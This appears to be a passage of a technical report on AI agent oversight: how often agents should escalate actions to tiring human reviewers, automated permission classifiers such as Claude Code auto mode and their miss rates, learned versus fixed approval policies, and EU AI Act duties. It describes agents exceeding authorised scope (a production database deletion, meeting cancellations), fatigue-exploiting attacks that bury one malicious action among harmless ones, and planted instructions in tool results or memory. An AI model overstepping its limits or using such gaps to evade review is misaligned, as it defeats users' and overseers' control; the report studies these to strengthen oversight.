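In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) worked out how many actions an agent should send to a reviewer whose attention runs down, using a simulated reviewer and 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 actions as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and deliberately included many ambiguous or disguised cases. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the system escalated every action that scored at or above a threshold.

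The simulated reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on n, the number of reviews so far, and on C, the reviewer's capacity:

**reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))**

The reviewer's reliability is 100% up to a capacity of C reviews, then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, reliability is 60% after 45 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

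| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the safest policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions. Sending all 125 lets more dangerous actions through, even though the reviewer sees them all, because the safe actions use up the reviewer's attention. Even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so escalating a dangerous action is always better than letting it run. When Turan left fatigue out and counted only the penalties for missed dangers and false alarms, the policy with the lowest total penalty escalated almost everything.

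The simulation involved no people, and Turan says the result follows from the assumed fatigue. If reviews tire the reviewer and the lowest-scoring actions are mostly safe, skipping some reviews will often be best. The simulation can't show the best rate for real people. The testers in Anthropic's experiment began at about 17%, far below the 100% the formula assumes, although that figure fell by a similar proportion. In Yan's comparison of permission designs, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone.

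The labels are also open to dispute. Turan had a language model label the same actions in the roles of three different reviewers. The reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). One called 87 actions safe and another only 45.

The order of the queue also matters. By Turan's formula, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who saw all 83 dangerous actions first would miss about 37% of them, compared with 42% under the best threshold, even if the system then escalated the safe actions too. No real score could sort the actions perfectly, and an agent in the middle of a task often can't wait. But the assistant could hold Ana's less urgent questions and show her the riskiest of them first, when she is fresh.

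An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a strict policy that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. With a policy that escalated 26% of routine actions, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions. After about 250, both policies let the malicious action through roughly 80% of the time, so asking less often delays such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

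### Earlier models of fatigue and workload

Turan attributes the idea of a reviewer who tires to a system called FALCON, and that of a fixed budget of reviews to one called DeCCaF. Both systems extend the learning-to-defer approach.

DeCCaF is the older of the two. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary learning to defer would send every case to the best reviewer, who couldn't handle them all. DeCCaF first estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right about each case. It then assigns a whole batch of cases together, minimizing the total error cost while keeping each reviewer within their workload limit.

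A case may therefore go to someone other than its best reviewer. Suppose an email and an order need review, and Ana has time for only one of them. She is right about 97% of emails and 90% of orders, while Ben is right about 75% of emails and 85% of orders. Ana should take the email and leave Ben the order, unless a mistake on the order would do more than 4.4 times as much harm as a mistake on the email.

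In fraud detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. It needs only one reviewer's answer for each training case, and a manager can change the workload limits each day without retraining it, for example when someone is on holiday. But it assumes a reviewer's accuracy stays the same up to the limit.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped that assumption. Their system, FALCON, tracks how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated person's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then declines along an S-shaped curve:

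**accuracy after the peak = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(s × (n − h)))**

Here n is the number of cases handled so far, h is the number at which accuracy has fallen halfway to its floor, and s sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 100 cases, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first 5 cases, then falls to about 85% after 38 cases and 73% after 60. FALCON learns by trial and error on many simulated sessions, within limits on the share of cases sent to the person. It can learn to save the person's attention for hard cases still to come, which no rule that looks at one case at a time can do.

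On four sets of images, FALCON was more accurate on average than four earlier methods. Its advantage depended on how fast the person tired. In one comparison, each method had trained on the relevant pattern of fatigue. When the person hardly tired, FALCON's average accuracy was 79.6%, against 78.8% for the next best method. When the person tired quickly, it was 72.4% against 67.4%. If Ana reviews only six decisions a day, modelling her fatigue would probably help very little.

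These experts were simulated too, but Zhang and colleagues also tested FALCON with a fatigue curve from a 1997 study of radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. That is the same 12-point drop as in Anthropic's experiment, but the radiologists lost less than a sixth of their initial rate, while the testers lost more than two-thirds. A developer therefore can't assume that a fatigue curve from one job fits another. FALCON also treats every case as equally tiring and allows no recovery within a session, even after a break.

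### Several agents waiting for one person

Attention can also run short when several agents need the same person at once, and each question then delays the others. In *When Should AI Agents Ask*, Wang and colleagues model a set of tasks, each with its own agent and one missing piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the information, do work that doesn't depend on it, or ask the person. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Every unfinished task adds a delay penalty, which is higher for urgent tasks, and searches, questions and answers have their own penalties.

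The table adapts their example to Ana's office. Each task lacks one fact and is otherwise finished.

| Task | Cost of delay per period | Chance that a search finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A: an urgent order | 4 | 75% |
| B: a routine order | 1 | 10% |
| C: an email to a client | 0.5 | 0% |

Ana is always available, a search costs 0.01, and asking and answering cost 0.05 each. If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first while B's agent searches. The total expected cost is 6.10, compared with 6.14 if she answers B first. When C joins the queue, answering A first costs 7.65 and answering B first costs 7.36, so she should start with B. The agent for A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves her free to answer C. If she started with A, both B and C would probably have to wait for her.

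Neither A nor B changes between the two cases, so a score based only on each task's own urgency and search prospects would rank them the same way in both. But the optimal order puts A above B in the first case and below it in the second, so no ranking computed agent by agent is always optimal.

Working out the best plan for a large set of tasks takes too much computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves smaller problems instead. It calculates what each task would cost if it had the person to itself, and what each pair would cost if the two shared the person. The difference is the price of sharing:

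**price of sharing = cost of the pair − cost of the first task alone − cost of the second task alone**

If two agents can only wait for Ana, who is available half the time, and their delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average. The pair therefore has an added penalty of 2. The policy estimates the future penalty for the whole set of tasks by summing the penalties for each task alone and the added penalties for all the pairs. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future penalties.

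In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this approach came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average. It cost 18% less than always asking about the most urgent task first, 29% less than searching once and then asking, and 31% less than asking in random order.

Coordinating the tasks accounts for little of that saving. A policy that planned each task sensibly but separately, as if no other task needed the person's attention, cost only about 1% more. The pairwise policy's advantage over it grew to 12% with 48 tasks. Somebody like Ana, with three or four tasks running, would hardly notice the difference, but somebody supervising dozens of agents probably would.

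Wang and colleagues also tried the policy with language-model agents that chose suppliers. When the person was rarely available and searches were expensive, it saved 11% over planning each task separately. That figure comes from only ten sets of tasks with widely varying results, although it is close to what the model predicted. A script played the person and always answered correctly. The model leaves out fatigue, so it accounts for delay but not for the mistakes a tired reviewer lets through.

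In the same model, the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses someone's attention. An agent with other work to do can sometimes do better by asking sooner, because the answer may arrive while it works. If the assistant still has to compare glove prices, it should perhaps ask Ana for the size straight away, keep looking through old invoices, and withdraw the question if it finds the size before she replies.

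### Automated reviewers

A second model can also save Ana's attention by reviewing most actions in her place. Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, but it now starts in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, as do edits inside the project folder and actions that the user's narrow rules allow. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the verdict. It also leaves out the results of tool calls because an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

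The classifier compares the action with more than 20 block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data or sending it outside the organisation. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. A fast first stage blocks when in doubt, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first stage flagged.

| Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
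| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff: harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Because the 17% comes from only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In a later test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

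When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason, and the action does not automatically go to a person. The agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, or it asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate agent that decides on requests to go beyond the sandbox. Requests to control an app on the user's computer still go to the user. OpenAI says that sessions with this feature stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval.

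An automated reviewer of this kind learns very little about the individual. In Claude Code, the instructions for interpreting actions and consent are the same for everyone. Users or administrators can edit three parts by hand: the list of trusted places, the block rules and the exceptions. Anthropic also says that a user's deny rules and explicit ask rules take effect before the classifier runs. But Anthropic describes no step that estimates from past approvals which mistakes a person minds. If Ana and Ben kept the default settings and typed the same request, the reviewer would apply the same rules to the same proposed action, even though Ana worries more about email and Ben more about orders. This makes an automated reviewer as impersonal as a fixed threshold, though it does consider what the user has said in the session. It also avoids one problem with learning from people's past approvals,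 which is that some of them were careless.

### When nobody has stated the limits

Automated reviewers do much worse when a request leaves its limits unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 software operations tasks. Each request has a clear goal but leaves some limits open, such as which files or jobs the agent may touch. Auto mode allowed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized.

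Part of the problem was that 36.8% of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work.

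In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. They then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

| Product | Actions beyond the limits that the reviewer approved | The same, with the limits stated | Legitimate actions blocked | The same, with the limits stated |
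|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 8% | 37% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2% |

Under the original requests, none of the three reviewers blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than legitimate ones. This was mainly because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. If Ana writes "cancel the old supply orders" and the assistant cancels Ben's as well, a reviewer with only her message has no evidence that she meant just her own.

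A stronger reviewing model did not solve this. It did not improve results for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. In a separate set of tasks, its blocks on legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the extra sentence, none of the three agents proposed a forbidden action. However, the reviewers still made some mistakes when they judged the old actions. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk and approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

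These miss rates affect when the assistant should ask Ana instead of relying on an automated reviewer. Let m be the share of mistakes that the automated reviewer misses and h the share that Ana misses. If blocking a legitimate action costs nothing, the rule is:

**ask Ana if p < 1 − I/((m − h) × E)**

If h is at least as large as m, asking her is never worthwhile. Suppose she misses one bad email in ten, so h is 0.1. Her email threshold is then 0.71 with Anthropic's 17% for m, and 0.95 with the 54% from the ambiguous tasks. Both values of m come from coding, so these thresholds are only illustrations, but they show how much more useful a person is when the request is vague.

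In those cases, one question about limits may be more useful than many requests for approval. If the assistant asks Ana at the start whether she means only her own orders, she can answer in a few seconds, and an automated reviewer can apply her answer to every cancellation that follows. Yang and colleagues took their limits from the benchmark's answer key, so their results assume that the person states every relevant limit correctly. They did not test incomplete answers or measure how often an agent would have to ask.

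## How learned policies fail and what should stay fixed

Unlike an automated reviewer's rules, which change only when somebody edits them, a learned escalation policy changes whenever new data arrive, so it can get worse without anyone deciding to change it. A research group at the University of Southern California had this problem in 2000 with office assistants much like Ana's.

### The Electric Elves

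*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, a system that gave each member of the group an agent named Friday. Friday could reschedule meetings when its user was late, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The designers first had Friday learn when to act alone. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees (sets of simple tests fitted to examples), one to choose the action and one to choose whether to ask.

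Early tests went well. In use, though, Friday would ask its user a question and wait indefinitely for the reply while everyone else sat in the meeting room. The designers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Some dramatic failures followed:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with his division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to choose.
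- One agent postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to the other people.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, after generalising from a few examples and running out of time.

The decision trees predicted what a user would choose, but didn't measure how bad each mistake would be. If the user didn't answer within the time limit, the agent also treated silence as permission, even for a cancellation. Scerri and colleagues thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle these problems, but only from a very large amount of data.

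They replaced the trees with a planner that compared whole sequences of steps. Friday could ask, wait a while, postpone the meeting once to give its user more time, ask again, and decide alone only if there was still no answer. The planner valued each possible ending in roughly this way:

**value = quality of the decision − cost of the wait − cost of any postponements**

It then averaged over the user's possible reply times. Scerri and colleagues estimated that people took five minutes on average to answer at their desks and an hour on a handheld device. The table shows the values of three plans under a simplified version of their model.

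| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act alone if there is no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 |
| Small meeting, user away | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, user away | 14.6 | below −7 trillion | 14.6 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the penalty for keeping people waiting grows exponentially, so only the ranking of the losses matters. Asking and then acting alone is usually best, but asking doesn't help when the user is away from a large meeting.

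Ten people used the new version heavily for about seven months, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the four failures happened again, and the remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. But the trial had no controlled comparison, and the users belonged to the group that had built the system. The improvement also came from design choices rather than better learning. The designers had set the penalties by hand, increased the penalty for each further postponement, and ruled out a fourth postponement.

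### Errors where the agent has stopped asking

A learned policy gets most of its evidence from the questions it asks, so once it stops asking about a type of decision, it gets little evidence that it should start again.

After ten approvals, Ana's estimate for routine orders is Beta(18, 2). Its 5th percentile is 0.77, just above her threshold of 0.75, so the assistant places these orders without asking. If her office then replaces its printers and only 60% of the orders are right, each order has an expected harm of 0.40 × 4 = 1.6 interruptions, compared with 1 for asking. A single refusal would lower the 5th percentile to 0.72 and make the assistant ask again, but Ana can't refuse these orders because the assistant no longer shows them to her.

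Asking too often tends to correct itself, because Ana's approvals accumulate until the assistant asks less. The errors that last are therefore mostly those where it acts alone when it should have asked.

An estimated error rate that stays the same while the number of unreviewed actions grows is a warning sign. An error rate of zero over 300 unreviewed actions may only mean that nobody checked them. For each type of decision, a developer can display how many times the assistant has acted since a person last gave a verdict.

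The separate count of correct outcomes remedies this, since returned goods and random checks don't depend on the assistant's questions. The choice of what to check also matters. Anthropic compared Claude Code's manual and automatic modes using flagged sessions, which can show how serious the flagged cases were but not how much harm went unflagged.

### Approvals given without reading

People approve many dangerous commands when they are clicking through prompts, so some approvals in any record are probably careless. A learned policy that counts these as preferences will ask less often about the decisions nobody was checking, and people will then be less likely to notice the mistake.

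*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests that unreliable approvals may be common. Of the 35 people who wrote rules, 17 approved at least one overreach action after saying the assistant should never do such a thing. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons. They spent an average of about nine seconds on each prompt, which is enough to read a short message but not to check a bank balance or an old email.

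Fast replies are a weak sign of careless approval, because Ana can recognise her usual toner order in a second. A better sign is an approval rate that doesn't change with the quality of the proposals. If she approves 97% of orders that score 0.95 and 97% of those that score 0.60, either the score doesn't track quality or she isn't reading the orders.

A developer can give doubtful approvals less weight. If each of Ana's ten approvals counted as a quarter of an approval, her estimate would be Beta(10.5, 2), with a 5th percentile of 0.65, and the assistant would keep asking about orders. That weight is arbitrary, so the separate count of correct outcomes is a safer basis for giving the assistant more autonomy. Asking her more often would make the problem worse.

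### One approval applied too widely

Ana approves one toner order from the usual supplier. The assistant could conclude that she approves that toner, anything from that supplier, office supplies in general, or all purchases. Her "yes" fits all of these rules, so what the policy learns depends largely on how the developer describes the order.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for comparing ways of involving people in an agent's permissions. It tests six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. No design was best in every scenario. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and the simulation showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one. Tests with simulated users can show that a broad rule causes errors, but not how often real people would accept one.

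People also write overly broad rules themselves. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It says that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules such as "allow anything that starts with python", which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule, so either nearly all or about half of the people with a rule had a very broad one.

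In their survey of production systems, Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's limits and that no systematic process narrows them again. They link broad access to a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. The agent was doing development work, but its configuration let it change live data.

A developer can detect an overly broad rule by listing the actions it has allowed and checking how many resemble the ones the person approved. If a rule that began with a toner purchase has also allowed a freezer and a software subscription, it is too broad. The developer can run the same check before saving the rule by showing Ana which of last month's actions it would have allowed.

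The policy can then suggest a narrow rule for her to confirm. Yan proposes that repeated approvals of messages to one recipient could become a rule allowing messages to that recipient, while messages to new people still need approval. As a different safeguard, Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any command, so the commands they would have allowed still go to the automated reviewer. The rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

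### From small decisions to large ones

An approval count gives a $50 order the same weight as a $2,000 order. Offices place far more small orders than large ones, so a good record mostly shows how the assistant handles small ones.

Suppose a wrong $50 order is as bad for Ana as 4 interruptions and the harm grows in proportion to the price. A wrong $2,000 order is then as bad as 160 interruptions, and the confidence threshold for ordering without asking rises from 0.75 to 0.994. Even if the assistant were right about 97% of large orders, as it is about small ones, the expected harm from placing a $2,000 order without asking would be 0.03 × 160 = 4.8 interruptions. The true error rate could be higher, since large orders tend to involve unfamiliar products and suppliers.

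This problem is easy to predict because the proposed amount is larger than any Ana has reviewed. The developer can keep separate records for different price ranges and have the assistant ask about anything above the largest amount she has approved. That limit should rise in steps as she approves larger orders.

If the assistant can repeat an action, it needs a limit on the total for a day or a week as well as a limit on each action. Twenty $50 orders cost as much as one $1,000 order, and the Friday agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times never made a long postponement.

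### When the model, the tools or the person changes

The record covers one model's work for one person, with a particular set of tools, during a certain period. If any of these changes, the old approvals may be weak evidence about the next decision.

A new model may be better on average but worse at Ana's orders, and its scores may mean something different from the old model's. A tool can also change while the model stays the same. If the supplier's website starts selling gloves by the case instead of the box, an order for forty becomes an expensive mistake, even though Ana has approved orders for forty many times.

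People's behavior also changes, sometimes because of the agent. Wu and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to grant permissions after an agent made a mistake. Some users of Electric Elves began arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent, Friday, decided they were late and postponed them. A system that relied on records of when those people used to arrive would then have made its own records out of date.

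A rise in refusals and corrections is the usual sign of a change. If Ana normally refuses one order in twenty, four or more refusals in the next twenty would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. The rise appears only after several bad proposals, and only where the assistant still asks. When the change is a new model or tool, the developer knows the date and can act before any mistakes occur. If every entry in the record lists the versions in use, the developer can give older entries less weight on the day of the switch and have the assistant ask more often until it has new evidence.

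Unannounced changes call for evidence that expires gradually:

**weight of an old response = ½^(age / half-life)**

With a half-life of six months, ten approvals count as five after half a year. Ana's estimate falls from Beta(18, 2) to Beta(13, 2), its 5th percentile drops to 0.70, and the assistant starts asking about orders again. Four more approvals raise the 5th percentile to 0.76, enough for the assistant to stop. Ana answers about four extra questions, but they check whether her old approvals still hold and limit how long an error can last in a type of decision the assistant has stopped asking about.

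With a shorter half-life, the assistant detects changes sooner but discards more good evidence. Ana's email would need so many approvals that, with any realistic half-life, the assistant might never be able to send it alone. That may be the right result, given how bad she considers a careless email.

### The case for a fixed threshold

None of these failures in the record can lower a fixed threshold. If Ana approves a hundred orders without reading them, some bad orders get through, but the assistant still asks about the next order that scores below the threshold. Anyone who can tamper with the record could teach a learned policy to stop asking. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems* reports that instructions planted in agents' memory files can be used to attack future sessions.

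A fixed threshold is also predictable. Ana can learn what the assistant will do with a given score, and a developer can test that behaviour before release. A learned policy may pass a test in March and behave differently in June because its data have changed.

When something goes wrong under a fixed threshold, an auditor needs only the score and the cut-off to explain why the assistant didn't ask. For a learned policy, the auditor also has to reconstruct the record as it was at that moment, including its weights, borrowed cases and similarity measure. Wang and colleagues similarly argue for explicit rules because software can instantly check whether a file is inside a permitted folder and log the result, whereas a model has to estimate whether opening the file serves the user's purpose.

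A single threshold for everyone is easy to defend within an organisation. Suppose a learned policy lets Ana's assistant spend $500 without asking but stops Ben's at $50 because Ana approves requests faster. Ben could fairly object. A fixed threshold also works on Ben's first day, when he has no history of approvals.

Where costs and reliability stay about the same, a fixed rule can do nearly as well as a sophisticated one and is much easier to maintain. The Electric Elves group also used its planner to decide when to stop collecting bids from possible presenters and assign the slot. Conditions hardly varied from week to week, so Scerri and colleagues replaced the planner with three lines of code that gave the human team leader time to choose and then decided automatically. In the logs of three past auctions, the planner had closed bidding with 25%, 14% and 29% of the time remaining. The new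 code would have closed it with 26%, 20% and 23%.

Some of these advantages are smaller than they look. A cut-off of 0.90 is predictable only if the scores are stable and mean the same thing after the model changes. Applying the same cut-off to everyone also gives unequal results, since one cut-off doesn't suit both Ana and Ben. Rules based on the action, such as a spending limit, keep more of the advantages because they don't rely on a score.

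Wang and colleagues also cite what companies deploy. As of April 2026, 14 of the 21 systems they examined let people write policies, and none relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent. Their argument is weaker now that Claude Code starts in auto mode, although most of the user's own rules still take effect first.

### Fixed limits with learning inside them

The developer can keep fixed rules for the decisions where their advantages matter most and let the assistant learn about the rest. Before each action, the software would go through these checks in order:

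1. If a fixed rule forbids the action, the software blocks it.
2. If a fixed rule requires a question, the assistant asks, however good its record is.
3. If the action is outside the range that the person has reviewed, by amount, supplier or recipient, the assistant asks.
4. Otherwise, the assistant compares its learned estimates of approval and correctness with the person's threshold, and acts alone only if both are high enough.

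Ana's office might forbid payments to unverified bank accounts and require the assistant to ask before signing a lease or sending a client a contract. Both rules would stay the same no matter how many toner orders had been approved. The learned policy would only decide whether to ask about things like supplies and routine replies.

Claude Code has similar limits, which Anthropic calls hard denies. The automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can also add other actions to the list of hard denies.

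Fixed limits have to cover the steps that lead to a forbidden result. The planner in Electric Elves let users forbid particular actions and situations. Some users ruled out moving meetings to lunchtime, and one rule stopped Friday from acting alone five minutes before a meeting if the other people already had information about the user's attendance. The planner worked backwards from these rules and avoided any step that could lead to a violation. Similarly, if Ana's assistant must ask before paying a new supplier, it should also ask before starting a free trial that turns into a paid subscription. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends keeping limits in place when an agent changes its plan.

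The list of mandatory questions should be short to save the reviewer's attention. Fixed rules cover only the dangers somebody foresaw, so the assistant should still ask about cases unlike those in the record.

### Slow gains and fast losses of autonomy

An assistant that asks too little may never receive evidence of its mistakes, whereas one that asks too much will soon see that it can ask less. Gaining autonomy should therefore be harder for the assistant than losing it. Using the 5th percentile already slows gains in autonomy. The developer can also let the policy add questions automatically but require Ana's confirmation before it removes any.

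An assistant with a long record of approvals can lose autonomy too slowly. After 90 approvals, Ana's estimate is Beta(98, 2), and one refusal barely changes it. If the refused email had another client's contract attached, the assistant shouldn't wait for the average to fall. One serious error should suspend its autonomy for that type of decision until someone has found the cause.

The same rule would ask too many questions about minor errors. Suppose 5% of routine orders are wrong, Ana reports every mistake, and each one makes the assistant ask about the next ten orders. The assistant would place about 20 orders alone between suspensions, so it would ask before roughly a third of all orders. Each question interrupts Ana once, while acting alone has an expected harm equivalent to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 interruptions. The rule therefore wastes the equivalent of about 27 interruptions per hundred orders.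 For orders, it makes more sense to let each mistake lower the estimate as usual and suspend autonomy only after an unusual run of mistakes.

### A record the person can read and reset

Ana can correct a wrong conclusion only if she can see it. The settings page might say that the assistant places supply orders under $100 without asking because she approved 17 of the last 18, with a list of those orders. She could then remove an approval she gave by mistake, have the assistant relearn that type of decision from scratch, or replace the learned policy with a fixed rule. Wu and colleagues also argue that people need ways to revoke old permissions and correct a permission assistant when it makes mistakes.

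Of the 21 proposed permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later, and two of those allowed changes only between sessions. Two other proposals learned from the user's choices while the agent was running but offered no way to prevent or undo this learning.

Commercial agents generally did better, with exceptions. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner tried Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, and could not revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it. The only permanent solutions they found were the operating system's controls, where available, and uninstalling the app.

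Deleting one entry may not undo its effects. *AC4A* (2026), which describes an access control system for agents, notes that removing a permission doesn't end access if another permission grants the same access. Learned policies have the same problem, but it is harder to see. If the developer has trained a model on Ana's replies, clearing the log leaves the model unchanged. A working reset has to remove overlapping rules, recalculate the estimates, and replace any model or saved summary that used the deleted replies. The page should then show what the assistant may still do without asking.

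### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system.

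Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a confidence threshold or require approval of every action, so both fixed and learned policies could comply. A learned policy that nobody can inspect or override would probably have difficulty complying. A fixed threshold might too if it sends people more questions than they can read, because they couldn't oversee the system effectively. The article does require one fixed check, for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

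An assistant that orders toner is unlikely to count as high-risk. If Ben used it to screen job applicants, it probably would, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as high-risk.

These duties don't apply yet. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations whose dates the Commission proposed to change. The final amendments, now in force, move the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety laws, have until August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

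## Testing a learned policy against a fixed one

Before a learned policy decides when to ask Ana and Ben, the developer should check that it does better than the fixed threshold it would replace. The developer first replays logged decisions, then runs the new policy silently beside the old one, then releases it for a few decision types, and then keeps auditing a random share of the actions the assistant takes alone.

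### Replaying logged decisions

In a replay, the developer goes through past decisions in date order, lets the policy learn from the earlier ones, and records whether it would have asked about each later one. The order matters because a policy that has already learned from June's replies will look better at predicting May's than it really is.

Replay is misleading because the log has Ana's verdicts only on the decisions the assistant asked her about. Her verdicts show which mistakes the assistant would have made if it had asked less, but not which ones it would have caught by asking more. If the old threshold was 0.90 and her own threshold for email is 0.98, the log has no verdicts on emails where the assistant's confidence fell between the two, which is where the new policy would help her most.

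*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows what a developer can learn from such records. If the log has both the system's answer and the person's for a case, the developer can compare them directly. If each case has only one of the two, the comparison is fair only at the cut-off, where the cases on either side are nearly alike. With a cut-off of 0.90, emails that scored 0.89 and 0.91 can show how much asking helps at about 0.90, but not at 0.97.

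A question can also change the rest of the task. If Ana's answer about gloves sends the assistant to a different supplier, the remaining steps in the log no longer apply. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, dealt with this by randomising. Their agents handled customer service for a simulated shop, and each tool call had an even chance of being reviewed first by a second model, GPT-6 Luna. From 2,280 such runs with a GPT-5 nano agent, they estimated how much nine selective policies would improve on never reviewing. One policy reviewed only the calls that looked up order details. They then ran each policy 456 times to check the estimates. The estimates and the direct runs both showed gains for all nine policies, and the direct result was within the predicted range for eight.

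In the randomised runs, for an agent built on Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data made almost no difference on average, but reviewing calls that looked up account details helped. The reviewer was a model and the agents were small, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to Ana's case. Her office also can't randomise whether the assistant asks before sending a contract. It can do so where mistakes are minor, but for serious decisions it has to check the unreviewed actions afterwards.

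Another option is to create the missing cases. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) proposes using a limited number of trial runs to test situations that matter for the new policy but are rare in the log. For example, the assistant could draft replies to old billing disputes for Ben to judge, without sending anything to a client.

### Correcting the record with random audits

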